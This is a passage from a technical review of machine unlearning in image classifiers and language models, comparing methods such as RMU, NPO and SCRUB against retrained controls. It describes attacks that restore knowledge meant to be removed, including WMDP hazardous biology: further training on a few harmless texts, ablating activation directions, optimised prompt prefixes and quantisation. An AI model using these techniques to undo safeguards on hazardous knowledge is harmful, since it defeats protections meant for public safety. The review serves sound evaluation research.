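NPO was not consistently better than gradient difference. With NPO, Llama forgot somewhat more and retained less. Ministral kept six times as many of the facts it was meant to forget and answered only slightly more of the retain questions. NPO's clear advantage was producing much less gibberish. SimNPO was not among the five methods compared, so the results don't show whether its changes to the loss would have helped.

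JensUn and JensUn++ beat gradient difference on both forgetting and retention in both models. This is better evidence of progress than beating gradient ascent would be. However, JensUn++ has the same kind of advantage as the competition entries, because its designers developed it on the same benchmark they used to compare it with other methods. The topics are also historical events and episodes in celebrities' lives, which have much sharper boundaries than virology or computer security.

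The training data made as much difference as the choice of method. Peleg and colleagues first used each method to make a model forget the *Challenger* disaster, training only on direct questions about it and a retain set of questions on related subjects. They then used the full SUITE training set, which adds reverse questions and retain questions that share the words or sentence structure of the forget questions. With the fuller data, the share of facts still known fell from 16% to 4% for gradient difference and from 96% to 12% for NPO. Gradient difference's accuracy on the retain set also rose from 23.8% to 45.2%. Researchers who train a new method on better data than the baselines may credit the method with an improvement that came from the data.

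RMU was the exception, because with either training set the *Challenger* model could still reveal every fact in response to at least one question. RMU is meant to remove broad subjects using long passages of text, so it may be poorly suited to a few dozen questions about one event. The result shows that a method's ranking on one kind of target may not carry over to another, though it doesn't invalidate RMU's results on WMDP.

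SUITE has no retrained model as a control. A model that knew nothing about the disaster might still guess *Challenger* when asked which space shuttle broke apart after liftoff, because there were only a handful of shuttles. Some of the remaining knowledge reported in the table could therefore be correct guesses. That is less of a problem for comparing methods, because all were tested on the same questions.

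### Filters and prompts that leave the weights alone

Guardrails are the simplest baselines, because they change what a user sees without changing the model's weights. Some are filters, such as those Thaker and colleagues built for TOFU and WMDP. Others are instructions that the operator puts before every question, telling the model to act as if it knew nothing about a subject.

Those filters did about as well as unlearning on some tests. If a filter blocks as many dangerous answers and does less damage to the model's performance on other subjects, unlearning has to offer some further benefit to be worth using.

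Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, but a score that a filter can match is evidence only of suppression. A filtered model has the same weights as the original, so all of its knowledge is available again as soon as someone switches the filter off. Showing removal requires a test that a filtered model would fail, such as further training with the filter off. A model trained without the hazardous texts would be a more demanding comparison than a filter or any other guardrail.

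Unlearning can itself produce something much like a crude keyword filter, which blocks harmless questions that contain a word and lets through dangerous ones that don't. In the experiment with the smaller training set, Peleg and colleagues found that RMU disrupted the model's answers whenever the word "Challenger" was capitalized, but not when it was in lower case. They asked which letter in the word is the first to appear a second time, a question unrelated to the disaster. The original model correctly answered "L", while the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". Yet the RMU model still revealed 80% of the facts when the questions included indirect ones that did not name the shuttle.

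### Why fine-tuning on retained data is less promising for hazardous knowledge

Fine-tuning on the retain set was a strong baseline for image classifiers, but there are good reasons to expect it to do worse at removing hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. The first is that the image benchmarks aimed to match retraining, while a developer removing hazardous knowledge wants to eliminate the ability altogether. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned network could still classify 55% of the forgotten images, as could the retrained network.

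The second reason is the retain set. An image researcher can fine-tune on all the training data except the images to be forgotten. A language model's pretraining data is far too large for that, and a developer who tried it would have to find and remove every text that teaches the hazardous subject, because any that remained would reinforce the knowledge. A small, harmless retain set such as Wikitext avoids this problem, but the fine-tuning loss then doesn't involve the hazardous subject, so training on encyclopaedia articles about other things doesn't specifically push the model to lose its knowledge of virology.

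Further training on harmless text can even undo unlearning, as Doshi and Stickland found with ordinary web text. Peleg and colleagues also see this risk when a developer unlearns several topics in succession, because each round trains the model further and may bring back an earlier topic. With JensUn++, Llama's answers still revealed none of the facts from the first three topics after the fourth was unlearned. But for many methods, the step that repairs an image classifier after unlearning could restore what a language model was supposed to forget.

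## Suppressed or removed: evidence from image classifiers

Many unlearning methods for image classifiers fine-tune on retained data to repair the network, and here too fine-tuning can bring back what the network seemed to have forgotten. One reason is that many methods change a classifier's outputs much more than its internal features. Researchers have shown this by comparing the features of unlearned and retrained networks, and by training unlearned networks further to see what returns.

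### Changing only the last layer

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head, often a single layer, has a set of weights for each class, which it uses to turn the features into a score for that class. The network picks the class with the highest score.

Suppose the encoder produces only two features, and a typical photograph of an aeroplane gives (4, 1) while a typical photograph of a ship gives (1, 4). The head's weights are (1, 0) for aeroplanes and (0, 1) for ships, so the aeroplane photograph scores 4 as an aeroplane and 1 as a ship. If the aeroplane weights are changed to (−1, 0), the same photograph scores −4 as an aeroplane and still scores 1 as a ship, so the network classifies it as a ship. Its accuracy on aeroplanes is now zero, but the encoder still produces the same features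 for both classes, and changing that one weight back to 1 restores the original classifications.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, showed how little the usual tests require. They froze the encoder of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained only the head, a single layer, to copy the original network's outputs with the score of one class set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds. The five unlearning methods they compared it with, which included gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn, took about 30 to 60 times as long. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero. The altered network came closer to a retrained one on a membership inference attack than any of the five methods did, and it came second on a measure of how far its output probabilities differed from the retrained network's. Yet its encoder was identical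 to the original's, so the training had removed nothing from the features.

They then examined features in networks that had been through real unlearning methods. In a retrained network, features of the forgotten class were scattered among those of several other classes. Gradient ascent scattered them similarly, but after random labeling or SalUn they still formed much the same cluster as in the original network. Jeon and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the features and the forgotten labels, which is how much the features reduce uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. Many recent methods left substantial mutual information.

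### Comparing features on a larger scale

Most of these tests use small image datasets. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and applied unlearning to 100 random classes at once in a larger network, ResNet-50.

They compared the features of two networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA). For one network, let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity between its features for images $i$ and $j$, after centring, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same quantity for the other network. Then

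$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The CKA is 1 if the same pairs of images have similar representations in both networks, even if the individual features differ. Kim and colleagues also tested how well the features could be used to classify images from other datasets, giving each image the majority label of its five nearest neighbours. Their feature score multiplies the CKA with the retrained network by one minus the gap in this nearest-neighbour accuracy. Their output score is based on gaps in ordinary accuracy. Both scores equal 1 for a perfect match with retraining.

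Two methods in the table have not come up before. Pseudo-labelling gives each forget image the retained-class label with the highest probability under the original network. DUCK moves the features of each forget image towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. The last column gives CKA on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects.

| Network | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Output score | Feature score | CKA with retrained |
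|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | – | – | 89.8% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9% | 79.5% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 87.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 8.3% |
| Random labels | 6.3% | 14.3% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 6.3% |
| SalUn | 10.4% | 19.7% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 9.7% |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 67.3% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 68.9% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 79.5% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 91.6% |
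| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.6% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 90.7% |

Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn looked good when researchers judged them by outputs on small datasets. On ImageNet they wrecked the network, and both scores show it. The larger task was enough to expose the problem, so a tester wouldn't have needed to examine the features.

Pseudo-labelling and DUCK score 0.94 and 0.96 on outputs, and 0.84 and 0.85 on features. By the same formula, the original network, which has unlearned nothing, would score about 0.81 on features. These two methods barely improved on that, yet they were the best on features of the nine that Kim and colleagues tested. The other seven made the network's features less similar to those of the retrained network than they had been before unlearning.

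Kim and colleagues also ran the methods with everything frozen except the last layer (the head). The features and output scores were much the same as when the methods could change the whole network, which suggests that the methods mostly alter the head even when they can change the encoder. The researchers regard this as a shortcut, because adjusting the head is enough to reduce the loss without reorganising the features.

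A high CKA with the original is weak evidence on its own, because retraining without 100 random classes hardly changes the features either. A network that has never trained on one breed of dog can learn much the same features from other breeds. Kim and colleagues therefore designed a harder version, in which the forgotten classes are those most similar to the images in the test collection, so that few retained classes can substitute for them. As they increased the number of forgotten classes from 100 to 300, the output scores of pseudo-labelling and DUCK stayed high while their feature scores fell.

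They extended the benchmark to two newer designs, the vision transformer Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. The control is weaker for these designs because both the original and the retrained versions started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains nearly all the same classes. The "retrained" networks had therefore probably already learned about the forgotten classes.

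Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, offer a reason the features survive. They replaced SalUn's selection of weights with a random selection of the same size, and then with no selection, keeping everything else the same. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the forgotten class was equally recoverable from the features in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget loss was in the network's last layers before any selection, so all three versions mostly changed the same part of the network.

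Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the head so that unlearning could change only the earlier layers. The network stopped predicting the forgotten class, but a linear classifier could still identify it from the network's features. Choosing different weights to update was not enough, so an unlearning method may need a loss that acts directly on the features.

### Recovering forgotten images without using them

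Comparing features doesn't show how easily someone could use what remains. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues measured this with a relearning test in *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025). Other researchers had already restored unlearned knowledge in language models by fine-tuning them, but the results were hard to interpret because nobody knew exactly which training texts had taught the knowledge or how a model without it would answer. With small image classifiers, Siddiqui and colleagues could specify the forget set exactly and retrain without it.

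The experiments used ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They also tested some methods on Imagenette, a collection of higher-resolution photographs. On CIFAR-10, the forget set contained 500 images, drawn either from the aeroplane class alone or from any class. On CIFAR-100, it contained a tenth of the apple images.

As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the choice of images mattered a great deal. Retrained networks classified nearly all typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes correctly, so there was nothing to recover. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore focused on atypical images, which a network usually gets right only if it has trained on them.

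They tested nine baseline methods, including SCRUB, NegGrad+, SSD, ℓ1-sparse, random labels and Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers was designed for language models and pushes a network's features for forget examples away from their original direction. Each method ran for 100 passes over the data. They then attacked each resulting model with ten more passes of ordinary training on the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 forget images added. They measured accuracy only on forget images that the attack had not used.

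SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random labels reduced forget accuracy on the atypical aeroplanes to about 50%, close to the retrained network's. Fine-tuning the unlearned networks on the retain set, which contains no forgotten images, raised it to nearly 100%. The retrained network's accuracy stayed just under 50% after the same fine-tuning.

The retrained network is essential to this result. Forget accuracy can rise during further training for three reasons: the network may recover something it still held, it may learn the forgotten images from the attacker's data, or it may simply get better at classifying aeroplanes. The retrained network never held the information, so only the second and third can affect it. Let $T$ be the further training, $w^u$ the unlearned weights, $w^r$ the retrained weights and $\text{Acc}_f$ the accuracy on forget images that the attack does not use. The evidence of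 incomplete removal is then the excess

$$\text{Acc}_f(T(w^u)) - \text{Acc}_f(T(w^r))$$

For SCRUB on the atypical aeroplanes, this was about 50 percentage points. When the attack used 100 forgotten aeroplanes, the retrained network also improved slightly, because training on some atypical aeroplanes helps it classify others. Subtracting the retrained network's accuracy removes that effect. When the atypical images came from all classes, the retrained network's accuracy remained very low, while several unlearned networks again reached nearly 100%.

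The attack worked best with images from the network's original training set. It recovered less when Siddiqui and colleagues used test images that were new to the network, particularly when the attack included few or no forgotten images. So training on more pictures of the same kind does not fully explain the recovery.

A population attack detected only one of the methods that recovered almost completely, random labels, with 94.8% accuracy. Its accuracy was 51.6% on SCRUB, close to the 52.2% on the retrained network. Siddiqui and colleagues note that their attack was simple and that a stronger one might have done better.

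### Distance from the original weights

The methods that resisted the attack better included ℓ1-sparse and fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had not moved the network far enough from where it started, and tested this in two ways.

The first was L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the original weights $w^o$ and the unlearned weights $w^u$:

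$$\lVert w^u - w^o \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (w^u_i - w^o_i)^2}$$

Random labels, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers had moved the weights only a little, while ℓ1-sparse and fine-tuning with weight decay had moved them further. In general, the network recovered less when its weights had moved further. Fine-tuning without weight decay didn't make the network forget the atypical images in the first place, although it had been one of the best methods in Cadet and colleagues' benchmark, where the images to be forgotten were chosen at random.

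The second was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks that lie on a straight line between two sets of weights:

$$w(t) = (1-t)\,w^o + t\,w^u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The interpolated network is the original at $t = 0$ and the unlearned one at $t = 1$. At $t = 0.5$, each weight is halfway between its two values. Siddiqui and colleagues measured accuracy at points along the line between the two networks, which are linearly connected if accuracy stays high throughout and separated by a barrier if it collapses in the middle.

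A barrier separated the original network from the retrained one, even though both had started from the same random weights. A barrier also separated the original from the networks unlearned with the fairly resistant methods, ℓ1-sparse and fine-tuning with weight decay, but not from the network unlearned with SCRUB. A plausible explanation is that training on the retain set pulls the network towards weights that classify the retained images well. If the original weights are close by and there is no barrier, the network can drift back towards them, and they also classify the forgotten images correctly.

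The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to the attack more reliably than the barrier did. Siddiqui and colleagues designed one method, described below, to create a barrier. It created a large one but moved the weights relatively little, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted the attack less well than methods that moved them further.

Neither measure can prove removal. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can move a network's weights a long way without changing any of its outputs. The reordered network would be far from the original, probably with a barrier in between, but would have forgotten nothing. Distance may still be useful for comparing methods that were not designed to exploit this.

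### Unlearning by moving the weights

Siddiqui and colleagues turned the finding into three new methods. The most direct, Weight Dist Reg, trains on the retain set and rewards distance from the original weights:

$$L(w) = L_r(w) - \lambda\,\lVert w - w^o \rVert_2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Weight Distortion is cruder. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set, much like the "erase and repair" entries in the NeurIPS competition. Neither uses the forget set. They rely on the network losing whatever the retain set doesn't teach it again.

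The third method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), tries to create a barrier by making the network halfway to the original perform badly:

$$L(w) = L_r(w) - 0.001\,L_{\text{all}}\!\left(\frac{w + w^o}{2}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{all}}$ is the loss on examples from both the retain set and the forget set.

Weight Dist Reg and Weight Distortion resisted relearning much better than the existing methods on CIFAR-10. Weight Dist Reg increases the distance on purpose, so its success is better evidence that distance matters than the comparison of existing methods is. The next table compares Weight Distortion and fine-tuning with weight decay for different numbers of passes. The last two columns give results after the attack that uses only the retain set.

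| Method | Passes | Test accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy after attack | Forget accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 1 | 93.8% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 10 | 92.5% | 94.5% | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 92.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 90.1% | 61.1% |
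| Weight Distortion | 10 | 86.3% | 52.8% | 89.9% | 61.4% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 89.6% | 58.6% |

Even after 100 passes of Weight Distortion, the attack raised forget accuracy from 45.8% to 58.6%, roughly ten points above the retrained network. Either some information remained or the control doesn't quite match this method. But the recovery was far smaller than the 50 points seen with SCRUB.

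Weight Distortion lowered test accuracy on new images to 86.0%, compared with 93.8% for the network that had been fine-tuned for one pass and had forgotten nothing. Further training recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Across all the methods, the most resistant had the lowest test accuracy, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a tension that future methods should try to reduce.

Unlearning with 100 passes also saves little computation compared with retraining, because it took about two and a half hours, while training the original network took about three. Weight Distortion can save much more, because a single pass gave almost as much resistance as 100.

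Running a new method (Weight Dist Reg or CBFT) after an older one (SCRUB or Circuit Breakers) also substantially reduced recovery. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a network against simulated fine-tuning attacks and was designed for language models, added no resistance here and took about nine hours.

On other networks and data, the results were less consistent. CBFT was fairly weak on CIFAR-10 but resisted the attack well on CIFAR-100. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable on ResNet-34 when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the settings from ResNet-18. Its test accuracy was higher than usual, which suggests that those settings changed the larger network too little. On Imagenette, the retrained network classified 63.5% of the forget images correctly after the attack, compared with 93.4% for SCRUB, 78.9% for Weight Distortion and 73.9% for Weight Dist Reg. SCRUB had hardly unlearned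 anything, since its forget accuracy was already 85.7% before the attack.

### Forgetting a whole class

Removing an entire class, such as every aeroplane, changes how the control, a network retrained without that class, should behave. Its accuracy on aeroplanes is zero because it never trained on them. But its features may still separate aeroplanes from everything else quite well, because it has learned about wings, skies and metal surfaces from birds, ships and lorries. A test can therefore "recover" a class from a network that never trained on it.

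Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, first published in 2025, tested ordinary relearning in this setting by fine-tuning unlearned networks for one pass on a few images of the forgotten class. Accuracy on that class generally stayed low. It rose in some cases with Boundary Shrink, which unlearns by moving the forgotten class's decision boundary, but the network then got much worse at recognizing the other classes. This attack was much weaker than Siddiqui and colleagues' ten passes over the whole retain set, so the difference in results doesn't show that methods remove classes more thoroughly than individual images.

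Ha and colleagues noticed that the features of forgotten images still formed tight clusters, and they designed an attack to exploit this. It takes a handful of images from the forgotten class, usually five, and averages their features to get a prototype $p$. It then mixes the prototype into the head's weights for that class, $v$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert} + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

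An image now gets a high score for the class if its features point in nearly the same direction as the prototype. The attack requires no training. Ha and colleagues chose α to limit the drop in accuracy on the retained classes to one percentage point, a drop the network's owner might not notice.

On CIFAR-10, this restored accuracy on the forgotten class to 95.3% after SalUn and 83.8% after DELETE, which trains the network to copy the original network's outputs with the forgotten class left out. Random labels reached 64.1%, but the retrained network reached 58.7%, so most of the recovery after random labels may come from features learned from other classes. Habbati and colleagues found in a similar prototype test on CIFAR-10 that the forgotten class was about 52 points more recoverable after SalUn than after retraining. The difference was small on CIFAR-100, because the retrained network's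 features separated the forgotten classes nearly as well.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, went a step further and used no images at all. Their attack needs only the unlearned network and the name of the forgotten class:

1. Generate random vectors the size of the network's features and pass them to the head.
2. Sort them by the retained class that the head assigns to each.
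3. Keep the vectors that the head classifies most confidently, with the labels it gave them. They help to preserve accuracy on the retained classes.
4. Take the vectors that the head classifies least confidently and label them all as the forgotten class.
5. Train only the head on both groups, then test the network on real photographs.

The uncertain vectors lie near the borders between classes, where a forgotten class may still have a region. They don't have to resemble real features of that class. A training step moves that class's weights roughly in the direction of the average uncertain vector, so scores for real images of the class rise if the images' average features point even partly in that direction.

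Dehghani and colleagues repeated the prototype attack alongside their own. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class in CIFAR-10 after each attack. Ha and colleagues' figures are for training images of the class, while the others are for test images and are averaged over ten classes. Bad Teacher trains the network to copy an incompetent teacher on the forget set, and Learn to Unlearn adds protective terms to gradient ascent.

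| Network | Prototypes (Ha and colleagues) | Prototypes (Dehghani and colleagues) | No images (Dehghani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.7% | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| NegGrad+ | – | 1.8% | 23.1% |
| SCRUB | – | 1.4% | 33.2% |
| Learn to Unlearn | 22.3% | 24.8% | 58.9% |
| Random labels | 64.1% | 41.5% | 71.6% |
| SalUn | 95.3% | 44.4% | 80.9% |
| DELETE | 83.8% | 75.9% | 95.2% |
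| Bad Teacher | – | 70.9% | 96.2% |

The attack without images brought DELETE and Bad Teacher back to about the original network's accuracy of 94.7%. It also reached 32.7% on the retrained network, which had never learned the class, so that accuracy must come from features learned from other classes. Fine-tuning and SCRUB did not meaningfully exceed 32.7% under the attack.

Each experiment needs its own retrained network as a control, because similar figures in the two prototype columns can mean different things. Learn to Unlearn has nearly the same figure in both, 22.3% and 24.8%. This is far below the retrained network's figure in Ha and colleagues' experiment, but more than twice that of the retrained network in Dehghani and colleagues'.

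Dehghani and colleagues summarise recovery in a relearning score. Let $R_f$ be the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class and $R_r$ be one minus any drop in accuracy on the retained classes. The score is

$$RS = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}$$

If accuracy on the forgotten class rises from 0% to 50% and accuracy on the other classes drops by five percentage points, RS is 0.66. They subtract the score of a network retrained without the forgotten class to get ΔRS, and treat only a positive ΔRS as strong evidence that something specific to that class remains.

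Their main results use the highest ΔRS among the ten classes, which is reasonable for a worst-case audit but more likely to pick up chance differences. By this measure, fine-tuning has a ΔRS of +0.18 on CIFAR-10, even though its average accuracy after the attack was slightly below the retrained network's. The large average differences for DELETE, Bad Teacher and SalUn are much more convincing.

SCRUB's results depend heavily on the task. It was among the most vulnerable methods when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had forgotten atypical images. It matched the retrained network when Dehghani and colleagues tried to recover a whole class from CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, their attack recovered 75.0% after SCRUB, compared with 46.7% after retraining.

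Ha and colleagues also proposed a defence, Spotter, which adds a penalty when the features of forgotten images resemble one another. The penalty scatters the cluster that the prototype attack depends on. With a strong penalty, the attack recovered only 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, and accuracy on the retained classes hardly changed. These figures are far below those for the retrained network, so Spotter makes a class harder to recover than if the network had never trained on it. The prototype attack changes only the head, so a network that resists it might not resist fine-tuning of all its weights.

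A failed attack is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. When Dehghani and colleagues used DELETE to remove five classes at once from a CIFAR-100 network, their attack without images recovered nothing, but the prototype attack restored accuracy on those classes to 39.0%, compared with 8.2% for the retrained network.

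## Suppressed or removed: evidence from language models

WMDP has no retrained model to use as a control, so testers have looked for attacks that restore a model's correct answers without teaching it those answers. Such attacks have recovered most of the accuracy lost to leading unlearning methods, in one case after further training on ten harmless texts.

### What each kind of test can establish

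A language model represents each token as a vector of activations. The vector passes through several dozen layers, each of which changes it, and a final decoder turns the result into probabilities for the next token. A tester who has the weights can look for forgotten information at any point in this process.

One way to tell suppression from removal is to read the activations at an intermediate layer with a separate decoder. If the decoder produces the correct answer, the model probably still computes it internally and the later layers keep it out of the output. If the decoder fails, that is much weaker evidence of removal, because the weights may hold knowledge that the prompt no longer triggers. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) could read the correct answers to WMDP's biology questions at the nineteenth layer of the original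 Zephyr-7B. RMU disrupts the activations much earlier, in the fifth to seventh layers, so the later layers are unchanged but no longer receive usable input.

A tester can also edit the unlearned model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights, for instance by cancelling a systematic difference from the original model's activations. A correction averaged over many texts can hold little information about the answers to a thousand separate questions, so if the model then gives those answers, they were almost certainly still in its weights.

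*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) both cite Zhang and others for the finding that quantisation can restore unlearned knowledge. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.62 to 0.64, and the quantised model can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values become 0.6, and the change disappears. Rounding adds no information, so any knowledge that returns must have been there already. Larger changes to the weights would survive the rounding, but they might still only suppress the knowledge.

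Further training is the most powerful of these tests and the hardest to interpret, because it can teach the model the answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues took models that had unlearned a set of news articles and attacked them by training them on a small part of that set. For a model unlearned with SimNPO, the score for reciting the articles rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The score before unlearning was only 56.3, so the attack must have taught the model something as well as uncovering knowledge it had retained. The experiments that follow deal with this problem either by training on texts that do not contain the answers or by testing on facts left out of the training.

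### Ten harmless texts

Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning is any harder to undo than ordinary refusal training. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues had unlearned the first with RMU and released it with WMDP. Łucki and colleagues made the other two, using NPO with an added retain term for one and DPO to make the other refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. They consider unlearning to have failed if someone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data almost unrelated to the forgotten knowledge.

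The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%. Łucki and colleagues used the benchmark's scoring rule, so a model could not lower its score by declining to answer.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the best single layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
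| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a few critical weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Training on ten retain-set texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU had lowered the model's score by 34.5 points, and training on ten texts restored 31.7 of them, or 92%. The same attack recovered 80% of the loss after refusal training and 66% after NPO. With 1,000 retain-set texts, all three models recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues call the ten texts unrelated, which is slightly too strong, since WMDP's retain set for biology consists of general biology. But the set excludes hazardous material by design, and ten texts on harmless biology can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about pathogens.

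Reading the layers' activations suggested that RMU had removed almost all the hazardous knowledge, but ablating a direction in the activations restored the original score without changing any weights. A tester who had only read the activations would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was almost entirely gone.

Refusal training fell between the two unlearning methods under most of the attacks. It was harder to undo than RMU in four of the five rows. NPO held up better than both against training and against edits to the activations, which Łucki and colleagues take as some sign of deeper unlearning. NPO also did more general damage than RMU, lowering the MMLU score by six points rather than one. Their refusal-trained model lost more than eight points, so it may not represent the refusal training a large company would do.

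A higher multiple-choice score doesn't necessarily mean an attacker gets useful help. With some prefixes, the RMU model conversed normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. With others, it picked the right multiple-choice answers but did not fully regain its ability to converse.

RMU's weakness to this kind of editing follows from how it works. It pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed vector, so an attacker who can estimate the push can cancel it. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, built a variant in which the target for hazardous text is the original activation plus a multiple of a chosen direction $v$:

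$$h_w(x) \rightarrow h_{w^o}(x) + c\,v$$

If training reached this target exactly, subtracting $c\,v$ would recover the original activations and all their information. Yet the variant does as well as RMU on WMDP. With a random direction, it lowered Zephyr's average score from 54.4% to 25.6%.

Dang and colleagues also tried directions that correspond to a concept. One of these separates prompts that ask for an answer in Japanese from prompts that do not. Using it lowered the WMDP score to 25.1%, but the model also began to include Japanese in half of its continuations of ordinary English sentences, up from none. So adding an interfering signal can lower a score to the level of guessing, and the interference can affect text unrelated to the forget set. Dang and colleagues used these variants to test how RMU works and do not present them as harder to attack.

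### Training on some facts and testing on others

Łucki and colleagues relied on the training texts being harmless. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a different approach that allows much more training. They collected facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. Knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975, for example, does not help anyone date the release of *Pac-Man*. They had a model unlearn all the facts, then trained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model's accuracy on that fifth rises, the training has recovered answers that were still in its weights.

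Their definition of removal needs no retrained model. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, treated as a random variable, and $\mathcal{U}(w)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

$$I(\mathcal{U}(w);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, if history had gone the other way and the texts had given 1949, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the untrained facts as an estimate. High accuracy implies that the weights contain a lot of information about the answers. Accuracy close to guessing suggests that they contain little.

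They used four sets of facts, each with 157 test questions and 628 training questions where they split it into fifths:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century;
- MMLU questions, grouped so that the training subjects had little in common with the test subjects;
- 785 WMDP questions, left over from 3,260 after they had filtered out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill;
- invented names with random years of birth, which the model learned through fine-tuning.

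Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to facts written as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so the model could not pass just by avoiding one format. They chose settings that reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%.

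They report a recovery rate, which divides the unlearned model's accuracy on the untrained facts by the original model's accuracy after the same further training:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after training}}$$

For the three sets that models learn in pretraining, this was above 88% with every method.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model gets 75% of the untrained questions right after the extra training and the unlearned model gets 66%. The recovery rate is 66/75, or 88%. But a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 33% rather than zero. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies to correct for guessing gives 41/50, or 82%. On either calculation, most of the knowledge in this example survived. Each accuracy also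 has a sampling margin of error of up to 5.5 points.

When Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, training on the other historical dates still recovered most of the forgotten ones.

Two controls support the method. The first was to run the same training on a model that had never learned the invented birthdays, to check that the training does not teach the answers. The highest accuracy reached was 31.2%, not far above guessing. The second was to run it on a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge, to check that the test can detect it. This model was taught the birthdays with the second half of its layers held fixed, then made to unlearn some of them with the first half held fixed, so the first half still contained everything it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and training on some of them raised accuracy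 on the rest to 83%.

The other three sets have no equivalent of the 31.2% control, because every model of this kind was pretrained on those facts. The MMLU and WMDP questions may draw on some of the same general knowledge, which training could improve. Comparing against an original model that received the same training controls for part of any such improvement.

The birthdays gave a different result from the pretraining facts. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on incorrect answers. If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, a model that had never learned them would have had a rate of about 31%, so these two methods seem to have removed most of the information. In an earlier version of the experiment, the forgotten facts came back, but the list of people contained duplicate names with different birthdays.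 Correcting the list after a reviewer's question reversed the finding.

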